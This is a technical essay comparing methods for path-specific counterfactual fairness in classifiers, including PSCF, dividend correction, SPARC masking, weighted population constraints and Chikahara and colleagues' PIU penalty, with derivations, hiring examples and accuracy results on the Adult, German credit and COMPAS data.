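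The penalty compares all women with all men, so it can miss errors in individual corrections. In the table, half of each sex has a noise estimate that is 0.5 too high, and the other half has one that is 0.5 too low. The two distributions are identical, so the penalty would be zero, yet every man's correction is wrong. A neural network could avoid this particular error by learning the missing term. But even a very flexible network cannot determine the coupling, because many different pairings of D(0) with D(1) are compatible with equal distributions of H.

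### Berkeley, Adult and German credit

Chiappa and Gillam (2018) tested the method on three data sets. The Berkeley admissions data cover 4,526 applicants, with 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women admitted. Department choice explains that difference, so the researchers added direct discrimination against women to the data. Predictions from department and sex were then 71.6% accurate, and predictions from department alone, the target for a fair method, were 67.9% accurate. PSCF reached 67.1%. Withholding sex would have matched the target exactly, so the test is little help in judging the value of correction. It does show that little information was lost by passing department choice through a latent variable and back, which the researchers did deliberately.

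The Adult data are harder. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the unfair pathways are the direct one from sex and those through marital status. Training ran without the penalty for 5,000 steps and with it from then on. The last column gives the penalty's measure of how much the latent variable for marital status depends on sex, multiplied by 10,000:

| Training steps | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Dependence on sex |
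|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

The latent variable still depended heavily on sex when accuracy was 81.66%, so that figure is not a useful measure of fair accuracy. By step 8,000, most of the dependence was gone and accuracy had fallen by about 1.5 points. Over the last 5,000 steps, accuracy fell by more than five points, but the dependence did not decrease further. Chiappa and Gillam describe the final accuracy as that of a dummy classifier. They also found that the latent distributions lost some of their separate peaks as training with the penalty continued, and left open whether independence requires this or the penalty is defective.

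In the 2019 version, which Chiappa published as sole author, the method's accuracy also fell as the penalty's weight β rose, from 81.2% with no penalty to 73.4% at β = 10,000. At β = 5,000 the histograms of the latent variables looked similar for women and men, and the paper treats the accuracy at that weight, around 78%, as fair. Accuracy without correction was 82.7%. By this reckoning, fairness lowered accuracy by nearly five points, but similar-looking histograms are weak evidence that the unfair effects had gone.

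Correction did not measurably lower accuracy on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants. The unfair pathways were the direct one and those through savings, housing and checking account. In the results reported in 2018, the corrected and uncorrected predictions were both 76.0% accurate at the end of training. In those reported in 2019, accuracy was 76.0% for every value of β. The latent distributions barely differed between women and men to begin with, so there was little to correct. The test set also had only 300 people, too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

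### Constraining the classifier or correcting the record

Chiappa and Gillam prefer correction. They argue that constraints on parameters distort the model of the data and discard information about individuals. If training removes the unfair effect by setting the influence of gender on D to zero, the fitted equation for D becomes false. A real man's record still contains the extra child, so feeding it to the classifier would bring the unfair influence back. Nabi and Shpitser's method avoids this by averaging over the mediators, but it then gives the same prediction to a strong applicant and a weak one with the same gender and qualification. In the 2019 paper's rerun of that method on the Adult data, accuracy was 73.8% with a constraint too loose to have any effect and 73.4% with a strict one, so almost all the loss came from the averaging.

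This is a good argument against constraining a model of the whole data set, but a weaker one against constraining only the classifier. The condition w_A = −α·w_D leaves the equation for D unchanged and removes from the record only the part of D that is due to gender.

Chikahara and colleagues, who later compared PSCF with their own method, object that earlier methods ensure fairness for each individual only under impractical assumptions about the form of the equations. To see why these assumptions matter, suppose that at some level of qualification women have two children on average and men three, with the same symmetric spread around each average. Under an additive noise model, a man with four children would have had three as a woman. Under a model that reverses deviations from the average, like the second one in De Lara's medical example, he would have had one. Both models fit the data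 equally well, but the choice between them could decide whether he gets the job.

Mistakes in the graph are just as hard to detect. The Alan Turing Institute's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* warns that a wrong graph can lead an assessment to certify an unfair model, and that nothing within the assessment would reveal the error. An advantage of correction is that it produces a corrected record, such as "two children instead of three", which an applicant can read and dispute.

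### Correcting the output with dividends

PSCF has to model the features as well as the decision. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness via Dividend Correction* (Hatano, Hara and Arai, 2025) instead uses a given causal graph to adjust the outputs of a finished model, which can be of any kind. The aim is to spare a company that uses one model in many countries from adapting it repeatedly, since judgements about which effects are unfair vary with religion, culture and nationality.

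Their tools come from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups share what they earn together. A group's dividend is the part of its earnings that its smaller subgroups do not account for. The Möbius inversion formula computes it by adding and subtracting the subgroups' earnings:

dividend(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subgroups T of S, including the empty one and S itself, and v(T) is what T earns. To see how this could apply to fairness, treat the two unfair pathways as the players and a man's chance of an offer as the earnings, with his strength held at its actual value:

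| Pathways set to A = 1 | Chance of an offer | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20 |
| A → Y only | 40% | 20 |
| A → D → Y only | 30% | 10 |
| Both | 70% | 70 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 20 |

The four dividends add up to his actual chance, 70%. Being a man contributes 20 points directly and 10 through children, and the two together contribute another 20 that neither produces alone. Removing these three dividends leaves 20%, his chance with both unfair pathways at the baseline. Efficiency matters because the number of combinations doubles with each additional pathway, reaching 1,024 with ten. Hatano and colleagues show that their correction runs efficiently. In their experiments, it outperformed existing methods that enforce path-specific counterfactual fairness during training and one that corrects outputs for ordinary counterfactual fairness.

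Correcting the prediction still requires D(0). The first two chances in the table are the classifier's outputs for a man with D(0) children, and neither his record nor the causal graph contains that number. Correcting his prediction to 20% therefore satisfies the criterion only if some further assumption supplies D(0) correctly. If A → Y is the only unfair pathway, this problem does not arise, but there is also little need for a sophisticated correction.

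### Masking the input

Recomputing features one by one is impractical for an X-ray with thousands of pixels. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024, since revised) replaces the counterfactual calculation with a condition on observed data. In its graph, a patient's sex affects the diagnosis, which affects the image, and this route is fair. Sex also affects the image directly, for instance through breast shape, and the classifier, which receives only the image, should not use this direct effect.

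Write A for sex, Y for the true diagnosis, X for the image and Ŷ for the prediction. The unfair effect over the whole population is

Σ_y P(y | A = 0) · Σ_x [ P(x | y, A = 1) − P(x | y, A = 0) ] · P(Ŷ = 1 | x)

If X is independent of A among patients with the same diagnosis, the difference in square brackets is zero and so is the effect. The proof assumes that no unrecorded common cause interferes. Under the same condition, the classifier also satisfies equalized odds, so its error rates are the same for women and men.

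SPARC is designed to create this independence by altering the images. One network, the generator, adds a limited mask to each image. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the patient's sex from the masked image and the diagnosis. The two networks are trained alternately. The generator is trained to make the discriminator's predictions uninformative while keeping the classifier's predictions accurate. The classifier stays fixed after an initial stage of training.

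The tests used two collections of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia, and a lung cancer data set, where it was to distinguish early from late stages. The gap below is the difference between women and men in the share of positive cases that the classifier detects, in percentage points:

| Data set | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 85.46% → 84.26% | 5.10 → 2.02 |
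| CheXpert | 85.87% → 85.80% | 5.05 → 0.98 |
| TCGA-LUAD | 98.47% → 97.85% | 3.57 → 1.39 |

The pneumonia classifiers were weak even before masking, so they had little predictive power to lose. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.64 before masking and 0.62 after. The results also depend on the generator's settings. When Tian and colleagues gave accuracy four times its usual weight on MIMIC-CXR, the gap grew to 7.58 points, larger than with no mask.

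The unfair effect can be nonzero even when error rates are equal, so the researchers also built an artificial model in which they could compute it. Masking reduced the unfair effect from 0.284 to 0.027 and lowered the fair effect only slightly, from 0.182 to 0.171. Adversarial debiasing, an older method that trains a second network to detect the sensitive feature from the model's output, reduced the unfair effect to 0.038 but also cut the fair effect to 0.061. These results are good evidence that SPARC separates the two pathways when its graph is correct.

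SPARC's target is much weaker than the criterion, however, because it concerns an average over the population rather than over people with the same record. In the hiring file where half the women and half the men have children, suppose the same is true among applicants with the same past decision. The number of children is then already independent of gender, so the generator has no information about gender to remove from it. But a classifier that uses the number of children can still have an unfair effect anywhere from −0.6 to 0 for a woman with children, depending on the coupling.

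The method also treats every influence of the sensitive feature on the label as fair. That may be reasonable when the label is a reliable diagnosis, but in hiring the label is usually a past manager's decision. Chiappa and Isaac point out the same problem with requiring equal error rates. A model that reproduces its labels perfectly has no errors to compare, so it meets the requirement while repeating all of the managers' discrimination.

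## Constraining the population average

The most tractable substitute for the criterion ignores individual records and requires only that the mean unfair effect, the average over all applicants, be zero or small. Because both decisions are 0 or 1, this mean is a difference between two probabilities:

E[Y(1‖π) − Y(0)] = P(Y(1‖π) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)

Suppose 40 out of 100 applicants would get an offer with A set to 0 everywhere, and 50 would get one with A switched along the unfair pathways. The mean unfair effect is 0.1 whether the 50 include all of the 40, so that ten people gain an offer and nobody loses one, or include none of them, so that 50 gain and 40 lose. An employer can therefore estimate the two probabilities separately, without the joint distribution of the two outcomes, if ignorability and overlap hold and there is no recanting witness.

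### Weighting the records

The sums over q, d and m given earlier are one way to compute these probabilities, but they require a model of how children and strength are distributed. Chikahara and colleagues instead average the classifier's outputs over the actual records and count some records more than others. They adapt the weights from an estimator that the economist Martin Huber published in 2014:

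P(Y(0) = 1) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w · c_θ(0, q, d, m), summed over women

P(Y(1‖π) = 1) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w′ · c_θ(1, q, d, m), summed over men

w = 1 / P(A = 0 | q)

w′ = P(A = 1 | q, d) · P(A = 0 | q, d, m) / [ P(A = 1 | q) · P(A = 0 | q, d) · P(A = 1 | q, d, m) ]

A woman's record already contains D(0) and M(0), so her weight only has to correct the mix of qualifications. If one in five highly qualified applicants is a woman, each of those women counts five times, for herself and for four men. (If gender and qualification are unrelated, as in the hiring graph, every woman has the same weight.)

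A man's record has the right gender and the right number of children for Y(1‖π), but it contains M(1) where the formula needs M(0). His weight is easier to read in this form:

w′ = [ 1 / P(A = 1 | q) ] · [ P(m | A = 0, q, d) / P(m | A = 1, q, d) ]

The first factor corrects the mix of qualifications, as it does for women. The second gives a man more weight if his strength is more common among women than among men, so the weighted men have the same distribution of strength as women. Bayes' theorem turns the second factor into the odds that someone with this record is a woman, divided by the same odds without knowing the person's strength. The resulting longer formula is more practical because predicting gender from the other features is usually easier than modelling the whole distribution of strength.

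Take a file of 200 equally qualified applicants, 100 women and 100 men. Twenty of the women and 80 of the men are strong. Half the women and three quarters of the men have children, and children are unrelated to strength within each sex. The chances of an offer below are invented:

| Applicants | Number | Weight | Chance of an offer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, weak, no children | 40 | 2 | 30% | 24 |
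| Women, weak, children | 40 | 2 | 20% | 16 |
| Women, strong, no children | 10 | 2 | 70% | 14 |
| Women, strong, children | 10 | 2 | 60% | 12 |
| Men, weak, no children | 5 | 8 | 50% | 20 |
| Men, weak, children | 15 | 8 | 40% | 48 |
| Men, strong, no children | 20 | 0.5 | 90% | 9 |
| Men, strong, children | 60 | 0.5 | 80% | 24 |

We can check the weight of 8 using the childless applicants, of whom 50 are women and 25 are men. Among the weak childless applicants, 40 are women and 5 are men. The long formula gives (1/3 · 8/9) / (1/2 · 2/3 · 1/9) = 8.

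The women's products add up to 66 and the men's to 101. Dividing by 200 gives P(Y(0) = 1) = 33% and P(Y(1‖π) = 1) = 50.5%, so the mean unfair effect is 17.5 percentage points. The classifier accepts 74.5% of the men, so the raw gap is 41.5 points. The other 24 points come from strength, which the constraint does not restrict.

### Rare records, large weights

The 20 weak men account for 160 of the men's 200 units of weight. If only 2% of men were weak, each weak man would have a weight of 80, and the estimate would depend heavily on which few happened to apply.

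Training makes this worse because a record's weight also multiplies its contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts θ. Neural networks usually train on small batches, and Chikahara and colleagues used batches of 100 on the German credit data. If 2% of men in the population are weak, a batch of 50 women and 50 men has a 36% chance of containing no weak men. The remaining weights are then so small that the estimate of P(Y(1‖π) = 1) cannot exceed about 20%. With three weak men in the batch, the estimate is above 100%. Successive batches can therefore push the parameters in opposite directions.

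An employer that owns the classifier can avoid the largest weights by using the women's records, which already contain M(0), for both probabilities. The employer sets gender to 1 in each record, runs the classifier again, and weights the women so that three quarters of them have children, as among the men. Childless women get a weight of 1 and women with children a weight of 3. The estimate is (20 + 48 + 9 + 24) / 200 = 50.5%, the same as before, but the largest weight is 3 instead of 8.

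### Fitting a fair world

Nabi and Shpitser proposed constraining such averages in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*. They look for a hypothetical "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the data in which the unfair effect lies within a tolerance band:

maximize over α: L(data; α), subject to ε_l ≤ g(data) ≤ ε_u

Here α contains the parameters of the whole statistical model, L is the likelihood of the data, and g is an estimate of the unfair effect. One of their examples is a construction agency that considers gender, number of children and a strength test. (The formula they print for it measures the effect through the strength test, which is the pathway they consider reasonable. This looks like a slip.)

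Applying the fitted model to a new applicant is awkward, as *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also stresses. The constraint may have changed the equations for the mediators, but the applicant comes from the real world, where the old equations hold. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore the applicant's own values of the features whose models they constrained, and average over the values those features would take in the fair world. With the sums as the estimator, the prediction in the hiring example depends only on gender and qualification. With inverse probability weighting, the constraint also affects the model of gender, so the prediction depends only on qualification. They accept this loss of information as unavoidable because they consider it discriminatory to use the information "as effectively as possible".

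In an experiment on the Adult data, the effects treated as unfair were the direct effect of sex and the effects through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high with a man's sex and marital status. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. About three quarters of the people in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate than the constrained model.

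Most of that loss probably comes from the averaging. Chiappa and Gillam objected to this step, and it caused almost all the loss in Chiappa's later rerun. Chikahara and colleagues applied the population constraint to the classifier alone and kept the full record as input. With logistic classifiers on the Adult data, accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.0%. Constraining the average therefore reduces accuracy only slightly in that setting if the employer doesn't also rewrite the equations for the mediators.

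The COMPAS experiment concerned only the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending. Without a constraint, the odds ratio was 1.3 and accuracy was 67.8%. Holding the ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy to 66.4%, and leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%. Nabi and Shpitser also imitated the COMPAS score with a model that did not use race, estimated an odds ratio of 2.1, and concluded that the score is severely discriminatory. But in Chikahara and colleagues' definition, Y is the classifier's output, so race has no direct effect on Y if the classifier never receives race. The estimate of 2.1 is for a hypothetical world in which outcomes match the model's predictions after averaging over race, but can still depend on race.

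A simulation in the same paper shows how a constraint can appear to hold when it doesn't. The true effect was about 3. Nabi and Shpitser fitted a deliberately wrong equation for the outcome and constrained the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect computed from the fitted model was within that range, but an estimator robust to errors in the outcome equation still gave 3.07. An employer auditing its own classifier knows the equation for Y exactly, so its risk of this error comes from the models of gender, children and strength.

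### The most accurate predictor under the constraint

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, start from the best unconstrained predictor and derive the smallest change that makes the mean unfair effect zero. Write c₀(x) for the unconstrained predictor, Δ for its mean unfair effect, and g(x) for the weight of a record with a sign attached: −w for a woman and +w′ for a man. If prediction error means squared error, the best constrained predictor is

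c*(x) = c₀(x) − Δ · g(x) / E[g²]

The derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier λ. Minimizing squared error plus λ times the mean unfair effect gives c₀ − λ·g/2 for each λ. Every prediction therefore changes linearly with λ, and the mean unfair effect reaches zero at λ = 2Δ/E[g²].

Suppose the eight chances in the table are the best unconstrained predictions. Then Δ = 0.175 and E[g²] = 8.5, and the changes are:

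| Applicants | g | Change in chance of an offer |
|---|---|---|
| All women | −2 | +4.1 points |
| Strong men | +0.5 | −1.0 points |
| Weak men | +8 | −16.5 points |

The changes cancel out across the whole file, so the employer makes as many offers as before. But nearly all of the correction falls on weak men, because changing one weak man's prediction moves the average 16 times as far as changing a strong man's.

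The effect on women is worse than the zero average suggests. Before the correction, the mean unfair effect was 17.5 points both for applicants who would be strong as women and for those who would be weak. After the correction, even when training reaches the optimum, it is +12.4 points for the first group and −3.1 for the second, which averages to exactly zero because the second group is four times as large. Strong women still have good reason to complain, and the correction has created an unfair effect in the opposite direction for the second group.

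The mean squared change in predictions is Δ²/E[g²], so for a given Δ it is smallest when some records have enormous weights. Nabi and Benkeser call this a "blessing of positivity violations". The benefit is statistical, and the few people with those records may not share in it. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge this problem and recommend checking which groups lose most and considering constraints that hold within groups.

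The formula can also give impossible probabilities, such as −6.5% for a weak man who started at 10%. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the change is also multiplied by c*(1 − c*), which shrinks as a prediction approaches 0 or 1. There is then no single-step formula for λ, so Nabi and Benkeser try a range of values to bring the estimated effect as close to zero as possible.

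Nabi and Benkeser tested the squared-error version on simulated data, with 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,600 records. They compared four ways of estimating the mean unfair effect: the sums, inverse probability weighting, the alternative weighting that switches the sensitive feature in the baseline group's records, and a combined estimator designed to tolerate some wrong models. With correct models, all four approached the optimum as the data grew, but inverse probability weighting had larger errors and a more variable unfair effect in small samples. With 100 background features, the alternative weighting did best at every size, slightly ahead of the sums. They had expected the combined estimator to have the advantage in small samples.

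When the fitted outcome model was wrong, only the sums and the alternative weighting still brought the effect to zero in large samples. Those two evaluate the fitted predictor, while the other two use the recorded outcomes and so estimate the unfairness of past decisions. Chikahara and colleagues' version of plain weighting avoids this particular error because it uses c_θ where Nabi and Benkeser's version uses the recorded outcome.

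### The price of each pathway

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, work out how much accuracy a predictor loses for each pathway that a constraint closes. The loss for each pathway depends on the order in which the pathways are closed. Suppose a predictor makes 10 errors per 100 applicants with no constraint, 12 without the direct effect, 15 without the indirect effect, and 20 without either. Closing the direct pathway adds 2 errors if it is closed first and 5 if it is closed second. Averaging over both orders gives 3.5 errors for the direct pathway and 6.5 for the indirect one, which add up to the total increase of 10. This average is the Shapley value, another tool from cooperative game theory.

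Their predictors must also keep the effects along the remaining pathways equal to those in the data, so the performance losses include any loss caused by that requirement. They train a neural network with a penalty for each violation, and raise the penalty weight λ whenever a statistical test on held-out data still detects a violation.

On the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effects of race, through criminal record and current charge, reduced the AUC by about 12%. Removing the association due to age and gender reduced it by 6%, and removing the direct effect barely reduced it. This last result is hard to reconcile with the 3.8 points of accuracy that Nabi and Shpitser lost by leaving out race. The studies used different models, measures of performance and racial groupings, and either result could be specific to its set-up. On a data set of credit card defaults, removing the indirect effects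 of gender reduced the AUC by 5%, while the direct effect was already close to zero. In US census data on salaries, removing the indirect effect of gender again lowered performance the most, but removing the direct effect reduced the gap between women and men most for each unit of accuracy lost.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. The criterion is stricter than the population constraint, so it never allows a more accurate classifier and can only increase that tension.

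### Effects that cancel

Suppose the switch along the unfair pathways raises the chance of an offer from 50% to 80% for half the applicants and lowers it from 50% to 20% for the other half. The mean unfair effect is

0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · (−0.3) = 0

Both probabilities are 50%, so the classifier passes even with a tolerance of zero. A penalty on the squared mean is also zero and has zero gradient, so it does not change the classifier during training.

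With some simple classifiers, unfair effects cannot cancel out across applicants. If everyone would have α more children as a man, the unfair effect of a logistic classifier has the same sign as w_A + α·w_D for every applicant. The mean can then be zero only if every effect is zero, so the population constraint is as strict as the criterion. Effects can have opposite signs if α varies between people or if the classifier can treat gender differently depending on an applicant's strength.

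Averaging absolute values would stop the cancellation, but the data do not determine that average. In the opening example, 40 of 100 applicants would get an offer before the switch and 50 after it. If all 40 are among the 50, ten people's decisions change and the mean absolute effect is 0.1. If nobody is in both groups, 90 decisions change and the mean is 0.9. Squaring the effects gives the same average, since each effect is 1, 0 or −1. For yes-or-no decisions, the mean absolute effect is the probability that a person's two outcomes differ, and Chikahara and colleagues penalize an upper bound on that probability instead.

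A constraint within subgroups is easier to estimate. If the applicants who gain 0.3 are highly qualified and those who lose 0.3 are not, requiring a zero mean at each level of qualification exposes both effects. The employer can estimate these means because gender doesn't affect qualification. But each subgroup needs enough people, and splitting the data worsens the problem of rare records with large weights.

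Conditioning on qualification alone does not help when the effects differ by strength, as they do after Nabi and Benkeser's correction. Although gender affects strength, both potential outcomes use the same value, M(0), which every woman's record contains. If U_D and U_M are independent, the employer can therefore also estimate the mean unfair effect among women with the same qualification and strength, using equally qualified men to estimate the distribution of D(1). In the example, this would reveal the 12.4 points that strong women still lose. If the employer also conditioned on those women's number of children, the estimate would again depend on the unknown coupling of D(0) and D(1).

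## Penalising the probability of individual unfairness

Positive and negative unfair effects cannot cancel if the employer counts the people whose decision would change. Chikahara and colleagues built their training method on this count. They define the probability of individual unfairness (PIU) as the probability that a person's two potential outcomes differ:

PIU = P(Y(0) ≠ Y(1‖π))

PIU is one number for the whole population and does not condition on anyone's record. A PIU of zero is still enough to satisfy the criterion, because it means that each person's two outcomes are the same.

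The reverse does not hold for classifiers whose decisions are partly random, which can meet the criterion with a PIU above zero. The lottery that accepts women on even numbers and men on odd ones meets it with a PIU of 100%. The table of chances in which effects of +50 and −50 points cancelled meets it with a PIU of 50%. Requiring a PIU of zero rules out both.

The data do not determine PIU, since no record contains both outcomes, so Chikahara and colleagues penalize an upper bound on it.

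### A bound from two averages

Write α for P(Y(0) = 1) and β for P(Y(1‖π) = 1), the chances of an offer in the two settings. The weighted averages from the previous section estimate both. The theorem holds for any joint distribution of the two outcomes:

PIU ≤ 2·[β(1 − α) + α(1 − β)]

The term in square brackets is the probability that the outcomes would differ if they were independent. The true PIU is therefore at most twice its value under independence.

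For the proof, let p₀₁ be the share of people who would go from a rejection to an offer after the switch, and p₁₀ the share who would go from an offer to a rejection. PIU is p₀₁ + p₁₀. Everyone in the first group is rejected before the switch and accepted after it, so p₀₁ is at most β and at most 1 − α. In the same way, p₁₀ is at most α and at most 1 − β. This gives

PIU ≤ min(β, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − β)

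It remains to show that the right-hand side never exceeds the bound in the theorem. Both expressions keep their value if α and β trade places, or if offers and rejections do, so it is enough to check the case where α ≤ β and α + β ≤ 1. The two minima are then β and α, and their sum is α + β. The theorem's bound is 2α + 2β − 4αβ, which is larger by

α + β − 4αβ ≥ (α + β)² − 4αβ = (α − β)² ≥ 0

The first step uses the fact that a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square.

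Chikahara and colleagues point out that a more general theorem about variables with unknown dependence would give a constant of 200 instead of 2. No constant below 2 would work for every α and β, because at α = β = 0.5 the PIU is 0.5 under independence but 1 for a classifier that reverses everybody's decision. The bound is loose when offers are rare. At α = β = 0.05, PIU cannot exceed 0.10, but the bound is 0.19.

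### The penalty and the training loop

The penalty is the square bracket, with estimates in place of the true chances:

G = β(1 − α) + α(1 − β)

Training then goes as follows:

1. Fit models that predict gender from the other features, and use them to compute a weight for each record.
2. Draw a batch of records and run the classifier on them.
3. Compute the prediction loss. Estimate α from the women in the batch and β from the men.
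4. Adjust θ to reduce the loss plus λ·G, and go back to step 2 with a new batch.

Chikahara and colleagues made 1,000 passes through the training records in batches of 1,000, or 100 for the small German credit data. The penalty takes about as long to compute as the loss. Their network used σ, so they could have trained it with gradient sampling, which has a convergence guarantee, but they used stochastic gradient descent, which does not.

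To see what the penalty does, take the file of 200 applicants from the previous section, where α was 33% and β was 50.5%. The slopes of G are

∂G/∂α = 1 − 2β and ∂G/∂β = 1 − 2α

At the start the slopes are −0.01 for α and 0.34 for β, so the fastest way to reduce G is to lower β, men's chances. Once β is below 50%, the slope for α becomes positive, so reducing women's chances also reduces the penalty. Raising women's chances would narrow the gap between the two settings, but it would increase G.

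Some algebra shows why. Twice the penalty is

2G = (α − β)² + [1 − (1 − α − β)²]

The first term is the square of the mean unfair effect. The second depends only on α + β and is zero only when the classifier accepts nobody or everybody. The penalty therefore constrains the population mean and also discourages making different decisions about different people.

### What two averages can reveal about PIU

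The exact limits on PIU, given α and β, are

|α − β| ≤ PIU ≤ min(β, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − β)

The lower limit holds because p₀₁ − p₁₀ = β − α, and the sum of two non-negative numbers is at least the size of their difference. The upper limit is the intermediate step in the proof above, and it simplifies to 1 − |1 − α − β|. Some values:

| α | β | Lowest possible PIU | Highest possible PIU | Theorem's bound |
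|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 0.505 | 0.175 | 0.835 | 1.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chikahara and colleagues' main argument against constraining the mean concerns the first row. A mean constraint always permits α = β = 0.5, however strict its tolerance, and at that point PIU could be anything from 0 to 100%. The argument is correct, and a small enough value of G rules out every point where PIU could be large, including this one.

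It also rules out points at which PIU is small. Suppose that in the file of 200 (the second row), nobody would have children only as a woman, and both potential outcomes share the same random draw. Then every unfair effect is positive, and PIU equals the lower limit of 17.5%. The theorem's bound is above 100%, so it gives no information.

### Nearly everyone gets the same decision

Suppose a classifier ignores gender and children, makes a yes-or-no decision from qualification and strength, and accepts 25% of applicants at the strength they would have as women. The switch changes nothing that this classifier uses, so α = β = 0.25 and PIU is zero, but the bound is 0.75. A classifier that accepted one quarter of the applicants before the switch and an entirely different quarter after it would have the same bound but a PIU of 0.5. The penalty is the same for both classifiers because it depends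 only on α and β.

Worse, the penalty still affects a classifier that is already fair. When both chances are equal and below one half, rejecting more people lowers G, so training will sacrifice accuracy to do so.

Chikahara and colleagues explain the guarantee by letting λ go to infinity. The pair (α, β) then approaches (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the two outcomes agree for everyone, but only because almost every applicant is rejected in both settings or accepted in both. For the bound to certify a PIU of at most 10% when α and β are equal, the classifier must accept at most 2.6% of people or at least 97.4%. Using the exact upper limit instead of the theorem's bound would change these figures to 5% and 95%, but few employers could use a classifier under either restriction.

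Chikahara offers a partial answer in *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the method. Because α and β are weighted averages, the classifier need not give everyone a chance of 0 or 1. Controlling the predictions for people with large weights is enough. But Chikahara notes that the weights do not measure how much anyone suffers from discrimination.

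The weights also allow a classifier to accept some men while rejecting nearly all women. In the hiring graph gender is unrelated to qualification, so α is women's average chance of an offer. If α is close to zero, the classifier rejects nearly all women. To keep the penalty small, it must also reject men of ordinary strength, but accepting the strongest men barely raises the penalty, because few women are that strong and these men therefore have tiny weights in β. An employer could therefore train with a very large λ and still hire a few exceptionally strong men and no women. With A = 0 as the baseline, the PIU of this classifier can be zero, because no applicant would reach the required strength as a woman and everyone is therefore rejected in both potential outcomes.

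A moderate λ gives the classifier more freedom but provides a weaker guarantee. Limiting G to 0.2 permits equal chances of up to 11% and guarantees only that PIU is below 23%. At a limit of 0.5 or more, there is no guarantee, because α = β = 0.5 is allowed again.

### Bounding within groups

The bound is loose partly because it allows for highly qualified applicants losing their offers after the switch and unqualified ones gaining them. An employer can check this by estimating α and β separately at each level of qualification, computing a limit on PIU at each level, and averaging the limits.

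Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, prove that this kind of step helps in a related problem. They study what fraction of patients a medical treatment harms directly and what fraction it harms through a mediator, such as toxicity. A patient is directly harmed if they would be worse off with the treatment even if toxicity stayed at the level it would have had without it. As with PIU, the answer depends on a joint distribution that cannot be determined even from a randomized trial, so they derive upper and lower limits. They compute the limits for patients with the same background features and then average them. By Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average, this interval is never wider than the one computed from population averages.

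They also show why one has to count harm along each pathway separately. In their example, the direct pathway harms half the patients and the mediator harms the other half, but each patient's other pathway offsets the harm, so the treatment as a whole harms nobody.

The paper's result concerns treatments, so applying it to classifiers is an inference, though a short one. The highest possible PIU, 1 − |1 − α − β|, is a concave function of α and β, so its average over the levels of qualification cannot exceed its value at the average α and β.

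For the product formula in the theorem, the same argument does not work, because that formula is not concave. Averaging it over levels of qualification gives

(overall bound) − 4·Cov(α_q, β_q)

where α_q and β_q are the chances at level q and Cov is their covariance across levels. The grouped version is tighter if levels with a high α_q also tend to have a high β_q. That should be true of any classifier that rewards qualification in both settings, but it is not a mathematical certainty.

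Suppose a classifier hires the most qualified quarter of applicants and ignores everything else. In the top quarter α_q = β_q = 1, and elsewhere both are 0. The bound is therefore zero at every qualification level, and so is its average. Without grouping, the bound is 0.75. Grouping by qualification removes the pressure to treat qualified and unqualified people alike.

Grouping applicants by qualification does not account for differences in strength. If a quarter of the applicants at every level of qualification are strong enough for the job and the classifier accepts exactly those, the bound is 0.75 at every level. The employer would also have to group by M(0), which is possible if U_D and U_M are independent, as it was for the mean unfair effect. A classifier that selects strong and qualified applicants and ignores gender and children then correctly has a bound of zero.

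A bound that is valid for every coupling of D(0) and D(1) can be zero only if PIU is zero under every coupling. A classifier with that property must ignore both gender and children at any strength that women could have, so the strictest grouped penalty would have the same effect as deleting the two features. The penalty could improve on deletion only with a tolerance, which lets the classifier use some of the information in D while the bound stays below, say, 10%.

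If everyone in a group has a 30% chance of an offer in both settings, the group's bound is 0.84, because the bound allows for the employer deciding each potential outcome by a separate random draw. The employer can avoid this by making offers to everyone above a fixed cut-off and to nobody below it.

### Accuracy on German credit and Adult

Chikahara and colleagues compared their penalty with four alternatives: the mean constraint, PSCF, a classifier with no fairness constraint, and a classifier without the features on the unfair pathways. They used a neural network with two layers of 100 and 50 neurons for every method except PSCF, which has its own architecture. They trained on 900 people and tested on 100 for the German credit data, and trained on 34,001 and tested on 10,870 for the Adult data. They used the unfair pathways that Chiappa and Gillam had chosen.

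On the Adult data, accuracy was 83.2% with no constraint, 81.2% with the mean constraint, 75.2% with the penalty, 74.7% with the features removed and 73.4% with PSCF. Always predicting a low income is right about 75% of the time. The unconstrained network improves on that by roughly eight percentage points, and the penalty removes nearly all of this improvement, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight.

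A logistic classifier with the same penalty had an error rate of 24.8% (95% confidence interval 24.1% to 25.5%). The interval contains the 25% error rate of the constant prediction. Chikahara and colleagues rightly note that this is significantly better than the 26.6% error rate from removing the features, but that is a very low standard. The unfair pathways through marital status continue through education and occupation, so removing every feature on them leaves the classifier with little more than age and nationality.

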